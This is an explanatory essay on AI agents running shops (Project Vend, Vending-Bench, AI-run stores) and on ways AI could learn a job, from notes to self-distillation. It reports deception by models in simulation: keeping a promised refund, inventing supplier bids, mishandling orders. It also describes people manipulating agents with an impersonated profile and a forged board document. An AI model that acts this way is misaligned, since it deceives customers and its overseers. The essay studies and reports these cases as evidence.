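The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets on top of it and an iPad where customers paid. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the name Claudius, with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could search the web, send emails and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history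 would not fit in its context window.

Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, restocking and inspecting the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't reach real companies. The agent had no tool for seeing the room, so it depended on people to tell it what was there.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. But the shop lost money, and Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius to run a shop.

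### Where the mistakes came from

Claudius charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. A human shopkeeper would have noticed the fridge while putting out the cans, but Claudius couldn't, so its original decision is a fair example of missing context. When a customer later told it about the fridge, Claudius had the information but failed to use it and kept charging $3.

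Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. A shopkeeper who suspected a joke could have asked for the money first and made $85. Claudius knew about the offer and could look up the cost, so it didn't lack information. Willingness to please doesn't explain the mistake either, since getting the drink would have pleased the customer.

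It does help explain the discounts. Claudius gave 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up 99 per cent of its customers, as one of them pointed out. A shopkeeper would see that this was a price cut for nearly everyone. If a snack costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $2.50, the discount lowers the price to $1.88 and the shop loses 12 cents on each sale. Claudius agreed with the employee and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

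Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to grant requests. Claudius might also have forgotten its decision, if the announcement was no longer in its context window and it didn't check its notes. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven office vending machines run by several different models, says agents commonly gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

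In the report's most expensive example, an agent running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1, and a customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent worked out that he would get $50,000 of credit for $1,000, called this an incredible investment, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It had all the figures in the conversation and could do the arithmetic, but it failed to apply something any shopkeeper knows, which is that store credit is a debt. It asked Andon Labs for help only after someone questioned whether the business could afford its offers, and it eventually cancelled the orders.

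### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic published a second *Project Vend* report in December 2025. The company had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, without training either model to run a shop. The agent also got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before it ordered anything. It could now always see what the shop had paid for each item. The business expanded to New York and London, and it largely stopped having weeks with a loss.

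Anthropic lists written procedures among the most effective changes. Before quoting a price for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the cost and delivery time. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. People who had watched the first phase supplied this rule, so part of the improvement came from codified knowledge that Claudius hadn't worked out for itself. The rule would be useful in almost any shop, though, and Claudius needed no new training to apply it.

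Supervision by another AI helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash's supervision. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

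It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made them at overlapping times and kept no shop on the old arrangement for comparison. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Andon Labs reported in August that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human intervention, although it already had a shop with Sonnet 4 agents and an AI chief executive. The later improvement therefore probably owed more to other factors than to either of these, such as the procedures, the tools, Sonnet 4.5 or the drop in employees' interest in discounts.

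The agents still accepted bad proposals. An engineer asked for a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and Cash drafted one for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price was higher, and the customer would pay it if the price was lower. At 80 cents, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60, and it charged no fee for taking that risk. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, forbids such contracts. Few shopkeepers would have known about the law, but most would have asked why an office snack shop should take a risk on onion prices. The law is public and Claudius could search the web, so this was mainly a failure to check, made worse by enthusiasm for a customer's idea.

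### Customers who wanted to see it fail

Andon Labs reports that people tried to trick the agents several times a day at each of its sites. One group copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a human had to approve purchases. Andon Labs values these attempts as safety tests but admits that they make the shops less realistic.

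Reporters at the Wall Street Journal went further when Anthropic let them test Claudius in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the shop started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. According to a passage from the newspaper quoted on the forum Hacker News, an official-looking document convinced the AI chief executive that its board had suspended all profit-making. A human manager would have telephoned a board member to check, but the shop made everything free.

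Ordinary customers would rarely forge a board decision, but they would also be less likely to explain to a shopkeeper why a discount made no sense, or to offer $100 for a $15 drink. An AI in an ordinary shop might therefore do better or worse than Claudius. We can't estimate the difference from a few shops that one company set up, mostly in the offices of AI and technology firms.

### The rules of Vending-Bench

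Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe the original simulation in *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It emails wholesalers, and GPT-4o writes their replies using information about the real companies. A second AI agent stands in for the person who stocks the machine and collects the cash. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

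Customers exist only as a formula. GPT-4o chooses a normal price p₀, a normal level of sales B and a price sensitivity e for each product. Daily sales at price p are then roughly

B × (1 + e × (p − p₀)/p₀) × D,

where D adjusts for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and the program adds some random variation. Suppose p₀ is $2.50 for a Coke Zero and e is −1.5. Charging $3, which is 20 per cent more, would reduce sales by 30 per cent. Free Coke Zero a few steps away would reduce them much further, but the formula has no way to represent it.

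Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. The model's runs varied enormously. In the worst, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, tried to close the business, and contacted the FBI when the daily fee continued.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000.

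| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

The first three figures come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the fourth as a record. The fourth figure is about 18 per cent of the human estimate, but the comparison is only rough because TechRepublic describes a contest between rival machines.

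### What the simulation leaves out

The table compares the simulation with the shops in Anthropic's offices.

| | Vending-Bench | Office shops |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula for sales, with refund demands added in version 2 | Colleagues who haggle, joke, give advice and lie |
| Products | Items that fit the machine | Almost anything people request, including tungsten cubes |
| Suppliers | A language model writing as the wholesaler, with some dishonest ones in version 2 | Andon Labs' staff at first, then real sellers, with a human approving purchases |
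| Physical work | Another AI agent | People who charge by the hour |
| Competition | Rival machines, in some versions | A free fridge |
| Surprises | Those the designers thought of | Theft, onion contracts and a disputed election for chief executive |

The simulation can also teach habits that are wrong for a particular place. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the simulated machine sold more at weekends, as the designers had intended. A machine in an office probably sells less then, because most of the customers are at home.

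Real sales records can make a simulation more accurate. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six months of sales from 99 Chinese vending machines to simulate a network of 20. The simulation's total was within 0.7 per cent of actual later sales. Its weekly predictions for individual machines were off by 47 per cent on average, compared with 56 per cent for assuming that each machine's last four weeks of sales would continue. However, the researchers themselves chose the settings for how customers respond to prices, and did not check them against real sales.

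Four of the five recent models tested earned less than a program following fixed stocking rules. The program had no special insight into the sites either, which is a reason not to blame every failure on missing local knowledge. The agents struggled with planning stock, paying for visits to the machines and revising their methods after seeing results. *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket, also found that agents were far from stable over long periods.

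### Shops open to the public

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on Claude. Luna chose the goods and managed two employees, though Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims the agent makes most decisions alone and consults its human "Board" when tools break or it is unsure about strategy.

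*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (bzh.life), citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop had lost about $13,000, ordered too many kinds of scented candle and been short of staff on its first busy weekends. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn $500 a day to break even. Rent takes about half of that. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

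*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. A human manager would have seen that there was no stove, so the egg order may reflect missing context, although Mona could have asked before ordering. Missing context can't explain the tomato order, because it is common knowledge that canned tomatoes make a sandwich soggy.

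Luna also had trouble using information it already had. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Claudius had also lost track of its own decisions more than a year earlier, when it went back to offering discounts.

### Whether high scores predict good trading

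So far, high scores in the simulation have not reliably predicted profits in real shops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human in the first Vending-Bench, but its successor lost money in Anthropic's office. Newer models have done better in both settings, but the office shops got better tools and procedures at the same time. Andon Market's losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability, since many new shops lose money and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager. The café seems to have started well, judging by PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though curiosity about an AI-run café may have brought people in. A fair test would put models with high and low scores in charge of similar machines and compare their profits. Andon Labs had used six models in its offices by August 2025, but its report gives only their combined sales.

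The score can also reward behaviour that would harm a real business. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money. Opus 5 set its record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that Andon Labs had seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also scored much lower than they had. In the office, Claude's usual fault was giving customers too much. A simulation that corrects this by rewarding only the final balance may teach a model to cheat customers instead, which would drive them away from a real shop.

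## Ways an AI could learn a particular job while doing it

The clerk's accounts office has a rule that isn't in any manual. The firm normally takes the full thirty days to pay an invoice, but it pays small suppliers within a week. "Small" means someone who works alone and might miss the rent if the money came late, not someone who sends a small invoice or the local branch of a large company. A new bookkeeper would learn this from one or two corrections and remember it for as long as she stayed.

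Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI systems should learn from their work in the same way. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he estimates that AI developers use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing to run models for customers, and complains that this does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet a model is exposed to the habits of a particular organisation, and makes its mistakes there, only when it is in use. He suggests that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down, and a training procedure would then put what it had learned into its weights.

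More simply, the clerk can put the rule in the model's context window or have the system save it in a note for later sessions.

### The rule in the context window

Suppose the clerk tells the model on Monday, "We pay one-person businesses within a week." The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of its network computes and stores numbers for each token. When the model later reaches an invoice from a freelance printer, it compares the invoice with those stored numbers and uses the ones that seem relevant. The rule applies from the next reply until the session ends.

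Patel illustrates the difference between this and training with Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, but only 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on. Both figures are correct. The model has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 pairs of lists, with 128 numbers in a list and 2 bytes to a number:

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB.

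For training, he divides the size of the weights by the amount of text:

(70 billion × 16 bits) ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits.

The 320 KB is about 35 million times the 0.075 bits, but this ratio compares storage space, not knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to specify one, and the model can recompute the 320 KB from the text at any time. The 0.075 bits is an average, and training probably leaves a much stronger trace of a fact repeated in thousands of documents than of a sentence that occurred once. Still, the comparison helps explain why one remark from the clerk can take effect immediately in the context window but would have almost no effect as one more line of training text.

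A long context window also takes a lot of memory. At 320 KB per token, a million tokens take up 328 GB, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Thousands of customers can share one copy of the weights, but each customer's session needs its own storage. Newer designs store less per token, and Patel doesn't think the architecture is the main obstacle.

Customers pay for this reading. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, input makes up close to 70 per cent of the cost of coding agents at Cursor, even though Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. At the input price, a request with 500,000 tokens of office history costs $2.50 before the model writes anything, though discounts for rereading the same text can lower this.

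### How well models learn from what they are given

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use rules they have never seen. Specialists wrote 500 sets of material, such as the law of an invented country, the manual for an invented product or the results of an experiment, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Each set and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. The material contained everything needed for the tasks. When the researchers withheld it, the model they tried solved fewer than 1 per cent of them.

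With the material, ten leading models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1 per cent. One task supplied the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones and asked for an urgent flight with dangerous goods, using a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the compulsory request for airspace and did not specify which drone should fly or where.

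A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer that misses one counts as a failure. Wizwand's results page, *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, lists a system built on GPT-5 mini that met 63 per cent of the criteria but solved only 26 per cent of the tasks. An employee given the same papers might also fail a task by forgetting one detail. But many of the failures were serious. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 per cent ignored something in the material and 62 per cent misapplied something, and some did both.

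Models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or operate inside a simulated system, solving only 11.8 per cent of those tasks. An AI in the accounts office might have to work out the rule about small suppliers from three years of payment dates alone. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast website described a similar failure in an older model, OpenAI's o3. He gave it a chapter from a Latin textbook that prepares students to read Caesar and asked for a version that prepares them for Pliny. The model didn't pick up the chapter's unstated principles, such as when to repeat a word or explain one.

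The models in the first round of CL-bench are now well behind the best, but later results have not been dramatically better. A companion test, which Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes, replaces the orderly manuals with everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. That is closer to what an office would have. GPT-5.5 came first with 22.2 per cent, and twelve models averaged 14.5 per cent, according to BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*

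Better ways of presenting the material might help. The system on Wizwand's page solved 14 per cent of tasks without its extra method for handling context and 26 per cent with it. But *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods on the original CL-bench and found that they gained little over putting everything in the context window. The models had the information they needed, so these failures are mostly poor execution. An office that writes down all its rules can still expect an AI to get some of them wrong.

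### Six months in one window

Patel reports a reply to his proposal. The reply is that if new employees take six months to become worth their pay, a developer could build a context window long enough to hold six months of work, and the model's weights would never need to change.

As a rough estimate, an AI that reads and writes 500,000 tokens per task and does ten tasks a day would process 625 million tokens in 125 working days. At Llama 3's rate of storage, that would take about 205 terabytes for one worker. The largest context windows in early 2026 held one or two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

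Storage may get much cheaper, so this objection is not decisive. It is harder to tell whether models could use so much text. Another reader on Patel's site, who was working on the problem, believes that a long enough window is the right solution but says the first few examples help a great deal and later ones add little. In Dou and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Some of that drop may come from harder tasks, since a longer manual usually contains more interacting rules.

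Patel also thinks perfect recall is the wrong aim. A bookkeeper gets better by keeping a few general lessons from the invoices she handles, and she forgets the rest.

### The rule in a note

An AI can keep only the lessons from its work by saving notes. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that such notes can do most of what people want from continual learning, and proposes two kinds. Short memories, such as the company's preference for communicating in German, go into the context window of every session. Longer documents stay on disk, and the model opens them when it needs them. Each short memory takes up a little space in every session. If a model adds ten memories of 1,000 tokens a day and has 500,000 tokens to spare, it will run out of room after 50 days, though most memories could be far shorter.

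The hard part is writing a good note. Suppose a clerk explains on Monday which suppliers count as small, and the model records, "Pay small suppliers within a week." On Tuesday a new session reads the note, takes "small" to mean the size of the bill, and pays a $40 electricity bill three weeks early. When the model wrote the note, it needed to realise that a later session wouldn't know what "small" meant. Models can also apply a note where it isn't relevant. The essay reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations.

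*SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents written guides, called skills, for a variety of computer tasks, and found that the effect depended on who wrote them. Guides written by people raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points in the three set-ups that also tested guides written by agents. When an agent wrote the guide in one session and a new session used it without seeing the reasoning behind it, the success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no guide. The size of this harm is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study, which *SoK* (2026) cites, found a loss of only 1.3 points, but neither version found a benefit from agent-written guides.

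*Skill∞* (2026), from October, used the same benchmark to test a system that starts from a generic guide and improves it automatically.

| Guide | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent itself | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved automatically by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

So an AI system can produce useful notes if it also has a way of improving them. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found the usual weakness in guides that agents wrote for themselves for investment tasks, and suggests this was because the agents had too few steps and no chance to validate what they wrote. It also suggests that such guides might be more useful if agents kept them, tried them out and corrected them over many tasks, but it did not test this. After the early payment to the electricity company, the clerk could correct the note herself, perhaps changing it to "one-person businesses, whatever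 the amount". People did much the same for Anthropic's office shop when they wrote procedures for Claudius.

The model also has to find the right note when it needs it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that even guides written by people helped much less when the agent had to choose which to open, and when irrelevant guides were mixed in. An AI working in an office with four hundred notes about its suppliers would have the same problem.

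Patel doubts that anyone can gain a skill this way. He compares it to a student trying the saxophone for the first time, writing down what went wrong and handing the notes to another beginner. The comparison suits tacit knowledge, such as the clerk's ability to spot a bad invoice, but it fits the payment rule poorly, because a competent bookkeeper could learn that rule from one clear sentence.

### Whether agents improve with experience

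Two other benchmarks measure improvement over a series of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which is separate from CL-bench, covers six fields, including database queries, demand forecasting and games against an opponent. The tasks in a series share something that the agent can discover only by doing them, such as the opponent's strategy. In a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with its earlier attempts left in its context window. It scored 0.196 and cost less to run than the same model in Anthropic's coding agent, which scored 0.185. The gap is small, but the more elaborate setup evidently brought no advantage here.

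*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, gives results for newer models on a first and second trial.

| Model | First trial | Second trial | Cost of each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | $411, then $721 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | $221, then $506 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | $168, then $211 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% | $73, then $83 |

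All four did better the second time. The Claude models also used many more tokens, which may explain some of their improvement. Terra's improvement is stronger evidence of learning from experience, because it used only about 4 per cent more tokens.

### The rule in the weights

Training the rule into the weights would make it available in every session without a note. The obvious method is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Its best-known drawback is catastrophic forgetting, where storing the new material damages the model's earlier abilities. Patel adds that training a model to predict the transcript of a working day gives it the wrong target, since most of what people say in an office isn't worth learning.

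On-policy self-distillation is meant to avoid both problems. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Here both are versions of the same model, but only the teacher gets the extra information. "On-policy" means that the student is trained on answers it wrote itself. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used worked examples as the extra information. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that feedback on an attempt can serve the same purpose, so the clerk's correction might also work. The procedure would then run as follows.

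1. The student receives an invoice from the freelance printer, without the correction, and begins an answer: "Schedule payment in".
2. The teacher receives the same invoice and the correction, and goes through the student's answer one token at a time. At each point it calculates how probable it would have made every possible next token.
3. After "Schedule payment in", the student gives "thirty days" a probability of 0.9 and "seven days" 0.1. For the teacher it is the other way round.
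4. A training procedure adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Where they already agree, as on the printer's name, it changes almost nothing.
5. The process repeats with other invoices, until the student gives the right answer without seeing the correction.

If x is the invoice, c the correction and y an answer written by the student, training minimises the average over the student's answers of

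log [π_student(y | x) ÷ π_teacher(y | x, c)].

For the choice between seven and thirty days, the average is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. It falls to 0.51 when the student considers both equally likely, and to zero when it matches the teacher. (Shenfeld and colleagues found that a variant with the roles of student and teacher reversed worked better in practice.)

Patel likes this method because it needs no automatic grader and gives the student a signal at every token, whereas the reinforcement learning used for spreadsheet tasks gave a single score for a whole attempt. The weakness he mentions is that after the student's first serious mistake, the teacher is evaluating an answer it would never have produced.

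### What self-distillation has achieved

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model with 7 billion weights could learn about natural disasters that happened after its training ended. They generated questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, did not name a disaster.

| How the model got the information | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
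|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The correct article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning, especially on indirect questions. Putting the right article in the model's context window still worked slightly better, but the researchers chose the article for each question, which nobody does in an office. In another experiment, a model trained with self-distillation learned three skills one after another and kept the earlier ones with some forgetting, whereas ordinary fine-tuning largely erased them.

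The method took about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It sometimes gave the student model odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when there was no text. With a model of 3 billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the small model was not good enough at using the examples in its context window. With a model of 14 billion weights, it did seven percentage points better than ordinary fine-tuning.

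This dependence on the window is a serious limitation for Patel's plan. If the teacher misinterprets "small" in the clerk's correction as referring to the invoice, self-distillation will train that mistake into the student. A thumbs up at the end of a good week would not reveal the mistake, and the failures on CL-bench suggest that such misreadings are common.

It's also unclear how much the method changes the rest of what a model knows. Patel says it changes the model only as much as the task requires. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the plain version trains the student to fully match the teacher's probabilities, including any differences unrelated to the lesson. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the teacher was much closer to the original model than a conventionally fine-tuned model was, so both descriptions are partly true.

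The experiments used far more material than a clerk provides. The questions and answers about the disasters contained about five times as much text as the articles. Before an AI could learn from a remark about the printer, a person or program would have to create hundreds of correct practice invoices based on it.

Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is for the AI to do this itself by building a simulation of the office overnight and practising there. He cites EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a human novice after both had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined moves for each real one. But an Atari game has fixed rules, whereas a simulated office would contain only the rules the AI had already understood, so the AI might repeatedly practise using the wrong meaning of "small".

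### Why Cursor learns one thing from everybody

Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's 2025 trial used, already updates a model's weights from daily use. Its Tab feature uses the model to suggest a programmer's next edit. Cursor trains the model on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions frequently through the day. The company says the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. One resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

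A single rejection contains very little information, because the suggestion may have been wrong or the programmer may have changed her mind. Training also has to adjust the weights in small steps so that one odd case doesn't make the model worse for everyone. Over hundreds of millions of cases the random variation averages out, but only because every user is in effect answering the same question, whether the edit was welcome.

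The accounts office has a different question to answer, and perhaps twenty corrections a month to learn from. If Cursor's method pooled them with those of other firms, it would learn what the firms have in common. If half of them paid freelancers early and half waited the full thirty days, the shared model would not learn which practice to follow at a given firm, unless something in the invoices happened to reveal which kind of firm it was. This is why Patel sees sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, as central to the problem. Models have this ability within a session's context window, but so far not when learning through changes to their weights.

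### What companies had released by late 2026

Most products that seem to remember their users rely on notes. The publication Transformer explained early in the year that Claude's memory of a customer is text in a separate database, which the model consults while its weights don't change. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was solving, and that nobody had demonstrated this.

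Companies can also buy fine-tuning. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models with adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay unchanged. Each adapter is about as large as a short phone video. Adapters suit modest changes. Transformer compares them to sticky notes added to a cookbook, which will never turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

The start-up Engram comes closer to what Patel wants. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train adapters for individual teams on the teams' documents and their conversations with AI agents, and are working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey. For our office, the adapter would learn from old emails how the firm treats freelancers. Biderman claims that a model trained this way can sometimes answer a question in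 100 tokens when a leading model would need 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread the documents. The founders were speaking on a venture capital firm's podcast and gave no test results to support their claims. They concede that it is hard to keep frequently changing facts in weights.

If each customer has a separate adapter, somebody has to retrain every one when the developer releases a better model, while written notes carry over unchanged. A model that keeps learning is also harder to vouch for, because it passed its safety tests with weights it no longer has.

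By late 2026, companies were selling stored notes, fine-tuning on request, one shared model that learns continuously from millions of programmers, and early versions of models for individual teams. None had shown that a general-purpose assistant could learn each customer's job from ordinary use, as a new employee learns by working, and store what it learned in its weights.

### When simpler methods are enough

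Many jobs may not need anything so ambitious. Patel complained that language models didn't get better at the tasks he gave them for his podcast. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that ordinary fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning would probably solve this, but that no convenient product offered it. He added that in much other work, such as programming, failure to learn on the job wasn't the main thing holding AI back, because agents still got confused within three hours. The failures on the Remote Labor Index support him, since most came from poor work despite a full brief.

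Fine-tuning is most plausible when a task recurs and leaves good examples. The office has thousands of past invoices with payment dates, so a developer could fine-tune a model on them, perhaps without ever stating the rule. For a rule that took effect last week, writing a note is quicker than fine-tuning, and the note is easier to correct.

Even an AI with perfect memory might do poorly in its first week in an unfamiliar job, because it has nothing about that job to remember yet. It has to notice, for example, that the office paid its printing company early, ask why, and judge whether the same reason applies to the window cleaner. Perfectly remembering the past six months in another office would help only if those months had taught it how to learn the ways of a new one. Training in many simulated workplaces before release is one way to teach that.

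### Whether slow adoption shows a lack of ability

Patel and Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, think firms have been slow to hand work over to AI systems because the systems lack abilities that people have. Firms regularly hire strangers, and a capable newcomer finds out whom to ask and how things are done, and is soon useful without the firm reorganising for her. An AI with the same abilities should fit in at least as easily, so the slow handover is a sign that current systems don't have them.

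Others blame the firms' circumstances. The AI can't learn how the office treats freelancers if the legal department won't let it read the email. One reader of Patel's site called such access "an insane privacy violation" for everyone who had written in confidence. Someone also has to be accountable when a payment goes to the wrong account, and software can't be disciplined or sued as an employee can. Firms may have to change who approves what before an AI can do much, as factories had to change their layout to benefit from electric motors.

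Patel's side can answer that new employees also read confidential email and make expensive mistakes, and firms accept this because the work is worth it. This is a strong point about people, but firms have had a long time to develop contracts, references and insurance for them. It is also less certain than it sounds that newcomers fit in quickly. Patel mentions the common view that employees aren't worth their pay for the first six months, and another reader put the figure at 12 to 24 months for experienced salespeople who change companies. Firms hire them anyway because they expect them to improve. If present AI systems don't improve much on the job, they lack an ability that new employees have, and this would explain some of the reluctance to use them.

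Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing similar accounts departments at different firms. Half of the departments, chosen at random, would receive full access for the AI, a clear rule about who is liable for mistakes, and help reorganising the work. Within each half, some departments would use today's model and others a version that learns better on the job. If access and reorganisation made today's model much more useful, Patel and Byrnes would have overstated their case. If the better learner succeeded even in departments that had changed nothing else, Patel and Byrnes would be largely right. If both changes were necessary, only the departments with both would gain much.

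It would also help to test a skilled temporary bookkeeper working remotely with exactly the AI's permissions, seeing the same files and asking questions through the same chat window. The restrictions would be to blame if she also failed to discover the rule about small suppliers, but not if she learned it by Wednesday and the AI still hadn't by the end of the month.

Some evidence is easier to get from people who work for themselves. A freelance designer has no legal department and no colleagues to reorganise, so she can give an AI her whole inbox right away. If she still does her own bookkeeping after giving the AI a fair trial, the most likely reason is that it isn't good enough at the task.

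## Recording employees to train AI, and what they can withhold

Much of what an AI learns about a job has to come from people who already do it, whether the AI learns in advance or on the spot. According to La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*, Monumental, a Dutch start-up that makes bricklaying robots, interviewed bricklayers early in the robots' development and often got answers like "I've always done it that way." The company then studied hours of video and noticed that bricklayers vibrate the hand slightly as they press a brick onto the mortar. This helps the mortar get into the brick's pores, which makes a stronger bond, so Monumental designed its robots to do the same.

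### What video adds to an interview

Interviews failed to capture this kind of skill for the reason Polanyi illustrated with a cyclist, who can ride but can't explain how he keeps his balance. A bricklayer pays attention to the wall rather than his hand, so he can't describe what his hand does. A camera records the hand's movements whether or not he is aware of them.

La Nación points out that a wall embodies the bricklayers' tacit knowledge, but that studying thousands of walls would not reveal the best way to build one. By contrast, a support agent's chat is both her work and a record of how she did it.

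Somebody still had to pick out the vibration from everything else on the film and work out its purpose. The newspaper doesn't mention any comparison of walls laid with and without it, so the evidence that it matters is about as weak as the evidence for the baker's twist. The gesture is also only a small part of the trade. Inventors patented bricklaying machines in 1899, 1904 and 1924, according to *Where are the robotic bricklayers*, and mortar is still difficult for machines to handle.

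Video doesn't record how hard the bricklayer presses, how the mortar feels, or why he works as he does. If he stops for ten minutes before starting the next row, he may be letting the mortar stiffen or waiting for a delivery, and the film would look the same either way. A robot that copied the pause would sometimes wait for no reason. Showing him the film and asking why he stopped would probably get a better answer than asking a general question about his method.

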